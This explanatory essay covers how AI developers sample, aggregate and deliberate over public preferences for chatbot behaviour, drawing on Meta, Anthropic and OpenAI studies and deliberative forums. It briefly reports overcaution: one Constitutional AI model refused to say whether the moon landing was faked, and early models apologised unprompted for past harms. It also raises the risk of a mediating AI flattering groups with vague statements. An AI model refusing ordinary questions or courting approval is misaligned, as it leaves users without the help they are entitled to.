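Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States. The others matched Americans on traits such as age and religion, but a 40-year-old British Catholic may not want the same things from a chatbot as a 40-year-old American Catholic. A company with users all over the world also has to decide whether to represent its users, the adults of each country or everyone the chatbot affects.

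Matching a sample to the population on age or gender helps only as far as those traits predict what people want. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 Americans and Germans rate answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, so a sample with too few women would have produced different data. But people of the same gender also disagreed with one another. Among both men and women, agreement about toxicity was 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A sample with the right number of women can therefore still misrepresent the range of women's opinions.

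### Meta's survey of 15,000 people

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a paper by Meta researchers revised in February 2026, reports a study for which the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each national sample matched the population on age, gender, education and region, and the American sample also matched it on race. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and picked the best of four answers to each.

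The researchers chose three of the answers to express different values. They mostly used two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll:

- Traditional values stress religion, family ties, respect for authority and national pride. At the other end of this scale, secular-rational values stress reason, individual choice and openness to social change.
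- Survival values stress economic and physical security, and tend to go with low trust in outsiders. At the other end, self-expression values stress personal autonomy, tolerance, the environment and a say in public decisions.

Each prompt had four answers. Two leaned towards opposite ends of a scale, such as traditional to secular, a third was balanced, and the fourth was the ordinary answer of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. If someone says they are struggling with a loss, for example, a traditional answer might mention the support of their faith, while a secular one might say that healing takes time.

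The researchers scored each choice 1 for a secular-rational or self-expression answer, 0.5 for a balanced one and 0 for a traditional or survival one, then averaged each person's scores. GPT-4o scored the answers that 21 models wrote to the same prompts. In every country, people's scores were spread widely around the middle. In English, the models' scores were almost all at the secular-rational and self-expression ends, and matched only 41% of people's preference scores.

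To get that figure, the researchers took the lowest model score on each scale and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The other 59% were more traditional or more survival-minded than any of the models. That doesn't mean they disliked the models' answers, because the calculation left out every time someone chose Llama's ordinary answer, which people did 35% of the time in India and 61% in the United States. The researchers excluded these choices because Llama's answer usually leaned the same way as one of the other three answers, which gave that side two chances to win. Including them moved people's scores towards self-expression, although many were still on the survival side.

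The 41% is therefore better evidence that the models were alike than that people were unhappy with them. The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also old by now, and newer ones may behave differently.

The spread of opinion was similar in all five countries, perhaps because the prompts were about everyday matters rather than politics or religion. For prompts like these, a developer who recruited a narrow group in each of many countries could miss more variety than one who sampled a single country well.

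### Why the answers have to differ

Suppose a perfectly representative panel of tenants compares four draft letters to a landlord, all of them gentle. Forty per cent of the panel would prefer a firm letter, but they have to pick a gentle one, perhaps the clearest, so the data will contain no sign that anyone wanted firmness.

The Bradley-Terry formula shows why more votes wouldn't help. Suppose the reward of a letter is *w* × firmness + *v* × clarity, where *w* and *v* are how much people value each quality. The gap between two letters is then

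r₁ − r₂ = w × (firmness₁ − firmness₂) + v × (clarity₁ − clarity₂)

If both letters are equally firm, the first term is zero whatever the value of *w*. The predicted votes are the same whether people love firmness or hate it, so no number of votes can reveal *w*.

Preference datasets often have this problem, because developers usually have a model write each answer separately. When the researchers did this with their everyday prompts, only 15% of sets of four answers included a traditional answer, and 30% included a survival answer, on average across the models. Making a model's word choice more random did not reliably add variety. When the user wrote "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", GPT-4o began all four answers with "Of course!" and asked in each what was on the user's mind.

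*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* tested a simple remedy, which was to have a single model write all four answers together and tell it that they should represent diverse values. The paper calls this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of that kind less likely. It raised the coverage of traditional values from 15% to 60% and of survival values from 30% to 53%. One of GPT-4o's answers to the procrastinating user now suggested spending five minutes on the task, while another said that life isn't all about productivity.

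The researchers then tested whether a model could learn a preference from such answers. GPT-4o played a person who always chose the more traditional answer to prompts from PRISM, or always the more survival-minded one. The table shows how often Llama 3.3 70B, after DPO training on these choices, expressed the value more strongly than the original model. A result of 50% means training had no effect.

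| Where the answers came from | Traditional | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| One model, each answer written separately | 50% | 58% |
| 21 models, each answer written separately | 53% | 60% |
| One model, four answers written together | 82% | 85% |

Across two models, four training methods and both ends of each scale, writing the answers together gave the best result in 31 of 32 cases. GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the outcome, so the experiment shows that a chatbot can learn such preferences, not that people would like the result. The researchers tested only these two scales. Somebody still has to decide what counts as variety, and the panel can't vote for a value that the model leaves out of its answers.

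### People with no settled view

Even if a representative sample of people chose between very different answers, their choices may reflect opinions they made up on the spot. Ghafouri and colleagues base this objection on decades of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times often barely correlated. Many had no opinion but answered anyway. Others form a preference when asked, using whatever the question brings to mind.

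Suppose a perfectly representative sample contains 1,000 tenants. Of these, 300 firmly prefer a strict letter, 100 firmly prefer a gentle one, and 600 have no opinion and pick whichever comes first. The strict letter wins 900 to 100 if it comes first, but loses 700 to 300 if the gentle letter does.

To find out, the developer could ask the same people to make the same comparison a few weeks later, with the letters in the opposite order and the question reworded. The 400 with settled views would choose as before and the other 600 would switch. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend such tests, and also checking whether a person's answers to related questions are consistent. Developers could limit the cost by repeating only a small share of the questions. These tests won't detect people who consistently understand the question differently from others, such as someone who always takes "helpful" to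 mean comforting when others take it to mean informative.

In PRISM, one participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's rating of the same answer changed by at least 15 points. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. Because they picked only cases where the rating had changed, these figures don't show how common the problem is. PRISM's participants rated several answers side by side, so a greeting may have scored lower next to a better one. DPO uses only the order of the answers within each set, which may be steadier than the scores.

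A larger study of choices between two options found more stability. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the pairs over up to two weeks. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. They changed their answers most often on the hardest choices, where a developer most needs guidance. Some participants had begun to consider fewer facts about the patients, while others changed without a clear pattern. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI should follow the earlier answer or the later one. That depends on whether the person had thought it over or was just tired, and a developer can't tell which from the choices alone.

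A developer can also ask how strong each preference is. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found in a small repeat test that judgements of "slightly better" were so inconsistent that it tested its models only on judgements of "much better". This gives cleaner data, but it leaves out people whose preferences are mild but real. Another option is to let people learn about the question and discuss it before they answer.

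### What people mean by truth

Comparisons also can't record a wish that none of the answers satisfies, so it helps to ask people directly. PRISM's 1,500 participants each wrote a few sentences about how an AI should behave. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) sorted these by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was the only widely shared demand, at 49%. The next most common was being helpful, friendly or caring, at 23%.

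Participants who explained what they meant by truth wanted incompatible things. Some wanted the AI to present all sides and let them decide, while others wanted it to rely on experts or cite reputable sources. A smaller group mentioned scientific methods such as peer review, and some wanted facts even if they were unpopular or politically incorrect. If a tenant asks whether rent control works, a chatbot that reports what most economists think would satisfy people who want it to rely on experts and might annoy people who want to hear all sides. A reward model trained on votes for the "more truthful" answer would blend these standards into one.

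Participants disagreed about some features. Of the 229 who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. Many also attached conditions that a single vote between two answers can't express, such as that an AI should never sound human "unless otherwise asked".

These answers were spontaneous and averaged about 40 words, and people who didn't mention politeness may still want it. Two researchers who sorted the same answers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49). Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also argue that chatbots still state falsehoods because current methods fail to identify what people want. This seems doubtful, since a developer can know that people want accurate answers and still be unable to build a model that always gives them.

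### Three ways to count the same votes

Once a representative sample has given its opinions, someone must choose a rule for combining them to decide how one chatbot behaves. Suppose a representative sample of tenants rates three styles of letter about repairs from 0 to 100, and their ratings divide them into three groups. The ratings are invented.

| Style of letter | On good terms with the landlord (55%) | Waiting months for repairs (30%) | Reads little English (15%) | Average |
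|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatty | 70 | 30 | 10 | 49 |
| Legal | 60 | 90 | 20 | 63 |
| Short and plain | 55 | 45 | 50 | 51 |

A majority vote picks the chatty letter, the first choice of 55% of tenants. The legal letter has the highest average rating, because the people waiting for repairs rate it so highly. A rule that protects the worst-off group picks the short letter, which no group rates below 45. Asking more tenants would not settle which letter to use, because the three rules pick different letters from the same ratings.

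As described earlier, standard RLHF ranks answers by the Borda count, which here favours the legal letter even though 55% prefer the chatty one to it. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar example with colours, in which red wins although three out of five people put blue first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests that favouring broadly acceptable options in this way may be one reason chatbots can feel like "the safe average". The Borda winner often has a high average rating, as in the table, but *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that it need not have the highest.

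How ratings are combined can matter at least as much as who is in the sample. Ali and colleagues trained models on the same people's ratings, combined in different ways. Raters had disagreed at least somewhat on 85% of the answers. Training on every individual rating reduced toxic output about 53% more than training on the majority's rating. Keeping every rating also left about three times as many training examples, which may explain part of the difference. Using a five-point scale reduced toxic output about 22% more than using a yes-or-no choice.

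A developer can sometimes avoid picking one winner. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes training a separate reward model for each group or each person. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that people may find several answers acceptable, and that even methods designed for diverse opinions can lose this information by selecting a single target. A chatbot could offer the tenant all three letters. This works for personal matters but not for questions such as whether to invent a leak. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* adds that dividing people into groups changes who votes together but doesn't settle how to count the votes.

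### Cost, speed and coverage

After the survey, Meta built Community Alignment, a public dataset of comparisons between deliberately varied answers. The table compares it with the data companies collect from users, using Cursor as the example because it has published figures.

| | Feedback from Cursor's users | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | None for reacting | $28 to $90 an hour |
| Amount | Over 400 million requests a day to one model | 233,319 comparisons in total |
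| Speed | A retrained model as often as every five hours | Two rounds of collection, lasting 26 and 19 days |
| People | Whoever uses the product | 3,603 people in five countries |

If each comparison took five minutes, which is a guess, wages would total between $0.5 million and $1.8 million. A large company could easily afford that occasionally, but not every five hours. The comparisons gave Meta information that a thumbs-up doesn't. Annotators explained their choice in 44% of comparisons, and at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where people disagree.

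Despite the money spent, the sample was not fully representative. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports several obstacles. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. All annotators had to know some English to read the instructions and explain their choices. In India, 69% of the annotators were men. Meta ran the second round to recruit people the first had missed, then selected 2,215 annotators who were roughly balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within each country. It could not balance education, and about three quarters of the Americans in this group had completed post-secondary education.

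Meta also aimed to match each country's users of generative AI, not its whole population. The YouGov survey covered whole populations, but its participants judged answers to other people's questions. They might have used different criteria to judge answers to their own questions.

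## Would deliberation do better?

Deliberation could correct several faults of user feedback, but the main trials don't show whether it produces a better chatbot. When Anthropic trained a model on rules from the public, the participants had voted on those rules without discussing them. In the trials where people did discuss AI, the organisers didn't train a model on the conclusions.

### From a lottery to a reasoned judgement

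A deliberative panel is a group, usually chosen by lot or quota, that receives information and discusses a question before giving its judgement. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) counts citizens' assemblies, citizen juries and deliberative polls among its forms. Suppose a company convenes a panel to decide how a chatbot should help tenants write to their landlords. Each step addresses a different weakness of ratings:

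- Selection: the organisers draw names by lot, in numbers that match the population on traits such as age. Landlords can take part even if they never use the chatbot.
- Information: a housing lawyer, a tenants' group and a landlords' group explain what tends to happen after such letters arrive. A user who rates a letter on the day knows little of this.
- Discussion: tenants hear what a false report of a leak costs a landlord, and landlords hear how long repairs can take. People with no settled view have a chance to form one before they answer.
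- Judgement: the panel agrees on a rule and gives its reasons, for example that the chatbot should argue firmly but never invent a fact. A thumbs-up contains no reasons, and a rule can cover letters that nobody on the panel has seen.

Deliberation takes time, so a panel has to be small. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* draws on the political scientist James Fishkin's argument that equal influence, mass participation and careful thought are hard to combine. Of the three, chatbot ratings offer only mass participation, which a panel gives up to get the other two. The essay's example of a successful public consultation, on how the United States allocates donated kidneys, took 20 years.

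### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked the American public to help write rules for a chatbot. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) report recruiting 1,002 adults who matched the population on age, gender, income and geography. They admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI or talked about it with friends or family, because others had submitted off-topic statements in pilots. This excluded many people who had paid no attention to chatbots but may be affected by them.

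The participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements. They never talked to one another, although Anthropic's announcement, *Collective Constitutional AI*, calls the exercise "an online deliberation process". Huang and colleagues suggest that letting participants talk could produce more considered opinions.

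Polis sorted the voters into two groups by how they had voted. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

A statement had to score at least 0.723 to be kept. Suppose 95% of group A and 60% of group B agree with a statement. Group A had 708 people and group B had 386 in the raw data, so about 83% of all voters agree, but the statement scores only 0.57 and is dropped. The public's rules therefore left out both a statement that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare.

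*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That description is too simple for the two groups that Polis found, since either could block a statement, but it fits smaller minorities. If disabled people made up 5% of each group and all of them rejected a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would still score 0.90.

The researchers trained one small model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two sets shared about half their concepts, but the public's put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a test for stereotypes, and did about as well as the other at language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that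 the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

The public's model also matched Americans' answers to opinion surveys slightly less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group. Huang and colleagues think it more often declined to give opinions because its principles required impartiality. A model that follows rules people endorse can therefore resemble those people less, since someone with strong political views may still want a neutral chatbot. But the researchers had no direct test of whether either model followed its principles.

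### How a principle becomes training data

Suppose a panel writes, "The AI should help tenants stand up for themselves honestly." Anthropic's Constitutional AI method uses instructions for comparing answers, so a researcher rewrites the panel's statement as "Choose the response that most helps tenants stand up for themselves honestly." A model produces two letters to a landlord, and a grader model picks the one that better fits the instruction. That choice becomes preference data, which is used in training much as human ratings are.

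People's meaning can change at several points in the process. In the 2023 trial, moderators cut the 1,127 statements to 275 before scoring. They removed nonsense and duplicates, but also ideas they considered out of scope, such as that the AI should report illegal activity. The researchers kept enough of the top-scoring statements to give 95 distinct ideas, because Anthropic's own principles contained 95. They merged similar statements, so an idea that many people had proposed counted no more than one proposed once. Anthropic is not sure it struck the right balance here.

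The grader interprets the principles too. One letter may be firmer and the other more careful with the facts, and the panel's sentence doesn't settle which matters more. Huang and colleagues left such conflicts to the model. They also warn that people can agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it. For instance, a rule against inventing facts doesn't determine whether a letter may leave out that the tenant caused the leak. Asking a panel to judge particular cases as well as write principles would reduce this problem, though cases the panel hasn't judged will always arise.

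A principle also has no effect unless some of the training prompts are relevant to it. Anthropic used the same prompts for both models, and calls this "likely a mistake" because the prompts may not have been relevant to some of the public's principles. If no prompt involves the needs of disabled users, for example, the grader has little chance to apply a principle about accessibility.

Even with suitable prompts, the developer's technical settings can override the principles. Early versions of both models answered "hey" by apologising for previous harmful responses. Anthropic had given too much weight to data about avoiding harm, and fixed this by reducing the weight without changing any principle.

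### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people to judge answers rather than write rules. The participants lived in 19 countries and could all read English. Each person ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI picked prompts on which people could reasonably disagree. For each prompt, it generated three answers to reflect different opinions and took the fourth from GPT-4o.

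The company had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% is weaker evidence of public support for the Spec than it appears. OpenAI had trained the ranking model on data related to human preferences, so its rankings may have matched people's partly because it could predict their tastes.

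OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a model suggested edits to the Spec and kept those that brought its rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals. The researcher inferred that people would want a chatbot to take account of indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automated method missed. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. Nobody asked the participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant.

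This survey involved no discussion. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged each case separately, so someone could favour allowing erotica without having thought about children's safety. It concluded that more consequential changes would need more deliberation and advice from experts.

### Forums where people talked

Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberation in October 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend discussing 38 proposals on questions such as whether chatbots should seem human and whether people should be allowed to use them for romantic relationships. Participants received arguments, checked by an advisory committee, for and against each proposal. They met in small groups by video, using software that managed the speaking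 queue and prompted quiet members to speak. Each group then helped choose questions for panels of experts who disagreed with one another. Another 1,108 people answered the same surveys as the participants but did not deliberate.

When people who had used chatbots disagreed with people who hadn't, the non-users were generally more cautious. For example, they were much less willing to let chatbots be offensive. The gaps generally narrowed as each group moved towards the other. Ratings could not have produced this result, because people who don't use chatbots don't rate them.

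The table shows how many of the people invited attended, and how many participants thought AI had a positive impact.

| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attended, of those invited | 32% | 40% | 44% | 41% |
| Positive about AI, before | 78% | 56% | 66% | 50% |
| Positive about AI, after | 82% | 61% | 75% | 54% |

Participants became more enthusiastic, but in Spain and the United States, agreement that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data also rose by more than 11 percentage points.

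Stanford has since run similar events, including one with about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, described in Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*. In another, in November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. Six companies were involved, including Meta and Microsoft. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants were wary of agents that handle medical or financial tasks but more open to them if the user had to approve the final action. People can't express a condition like that through a rating. The lab announced another forum, with more companies, for 2026.

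Other panels have considered how institutions should use AI rather than how models should behave. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes an assembly of 40 randomly selected residents of Snohomish County, Washington, who met over three weekends to advise their local government. They considered more than 50 recommendations and approved 35. This took them more than 1,000 hours, or about 25 hours each, so a company could ask such a panel for rules but not for a steady supply of ratings.

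### The Habermas Machine

An AI could make deliberation faster by drafting statements that a group can agree on. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested such a system, the Habermas Machine, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Their experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of about five.

Each member privately wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings to choose which statements to show. The members ranked these themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner, which the system used to draft new versions for another vote. A round took about 15 minutes. The members exchanged views only through the machine, so their discussion was more limited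 than Stanford's.

In one experiment, members preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were participants who had received some training and the promise of a bonus, not professionals. People preferred the revised statements to the first versions in 64% to 68% of cases. Groups also became less divided, which did not happen when people only read one another's opinions.

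The developers trained the system to win approval, so it could learn to please a group as chatbots learn to please users, for instance by writing vague statements that each side reads as its own view. But outside judges rated its statements clearer and more informative than the mediators', which is evidence against vagueness as the main explanation for the system's appeal.

Whoever drafts the options can also steer the result. Suppose five people are choosing between a firm rule, a compromise and a lenient rule. Two rank them in that order, two in the reverse order, and the fifth likes the compromise best and the lenient rule least. The compromise beats either alternative by three votes to two. If the drafter leaves it out, the firm rule wins by three to two, even though everyone votes honestly. With the Habermas Machine, members could ask for the compromise in their criticisms, but the machine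 would still write the next draft.

Tessler and colleagues found that biases in the AI did not explain the changes in people's opinions. The first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, and the revised ones gave minorities extra weight. Other systems may do worse. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites research by Zhu and colleagues in which AI-written summaries underrepresented minority views and changed with the order of the contributions. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* adds that the model predicting people's votes may misread those who write in non-standard English. Tessler and colleagues tested a system built to find agreement, so their results can't show how well a group would resist one built to push people towards a particular answer.

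### How hard is it to manipulate a panel?

*From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) cites research showing that deliberative panels are not easily swayed by how elites frame an issue. Tessler and colleagues describe the evidence on citizens' assemblies as mixed, because some assemblies make opinions more alike and others polarise them. A panel does add one clear protection to those of a representative sample, which is that a participant who wants to spread a false claim has to defend it to other members and experts.

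A panel is small, though, and most people decline to take part. Suppose a company invites 10,000 people to fill 40 seats. Among them are 100 members of a campaign, who all accept, while only 5% of the others do. The lottery then draws from 100 campaigners and 495 other people, so the campaigners get about seven seats on average, although they are 1% of those invited. If a recommendation needs 34 votes, seven people can block it. Quotas for age or gender would not prevent this, because campaigners can have the same mix of ages and genders as everyone else.

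The Meta forum had a milder version of this problem. YouGov surveyed about 16,300 people from its volunteer panels, and a third of them were interested in taking part. Of those invited, 39% attended. At that rate, only about 13% of those surveyed would have attended even if everyone interested had been invited. Chang and colleagues weighted the results to match each country's population, but weighting can't correct for an unrecorded difference between people who give up a weekend to discuss AI and people who don't. The comparison group had also expressed interest, so it can't show what people who weren't interested would have concluded.

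Quotas can also give people a reason to lie about themselves. Suppose 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates volunteer, and the panel needs ten of each. A graduate has a 12.5% chance of a seat, but claiming to have no degree would raise it to 10 in 21, or 48%. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* reports that limiting such inequalities is essential to preventing this kind of manipulation. The lottery that Sana and colleagues used to draw their panel from PRISM limits them as far as the quotas allow. Of all the lotteries that satisfy the quotas, it is the one that gives the least likely person the highest possible chance, then does the same for the next least likely, and so on. That lottery could not help in this example, because the quotas alone fix both groups' chances. The organisers would have to check qualifications or relax the quotas.

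The organisers have the most influence. Meta selected the four countries for its forum, OpenAI picked the prompts for its survey, and Anthropic and its partner wrote 21 example statements for Polis. The rise in favourable opinions of AI at Meta's forum could reflect better information or a briefing that made AI look good. The advisory committee's checks make a biased briefing less likely but can't rule it out. An organiser could test for this by giving randomly chosen groups briefings by different authors and comparing the groups' conclusions. Participants could also choose the questions. In the German-speaking region of East Belgium, a permanent citizens' council can set the agenda.

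### Has a panel's decision bound a developer?

None of these companies' published accounts includes an advance promise to follow what the participants decided. Anthropic's trial had the clearest effect on a product. *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reports that Anthropic added one principle informed by the public process, which told Claude to be understanding of disabled people and accessible to them. Most of Claude's other principles were ones Anthropic had published in May 2023, before the trial.

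OpenAI's reviewers had the final say on changes to the Model Spec, and the company said it was less likely to accept changes to its highest-level rules. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) calls the discussion "public consultation" and reports what participants wanted, but does not commit the companies to doing it.

Developers have reasons to keep a veto. OpenAI's reviewers considered risks its survey could not reveal, such as the possibility that a more permissive rule would allow manipulation on a massive scale. A panel's members also answer to nobody if their rule causes harm. But a company that can choose among a panel's recommendations may adopt only those it already liked or those it can adopt with little sacrifice. If it had to publish its reasons for each rejection, outsiders could at least see where it had overruled the public.

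*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) instead proposes a global citizens' assembly independent of both AI developers and national governments. It would decide how fast companies should develop the most powerful systems, not how a chatbot should behave. Its decisions would still have no force unless governments or companies agreed to follow them.
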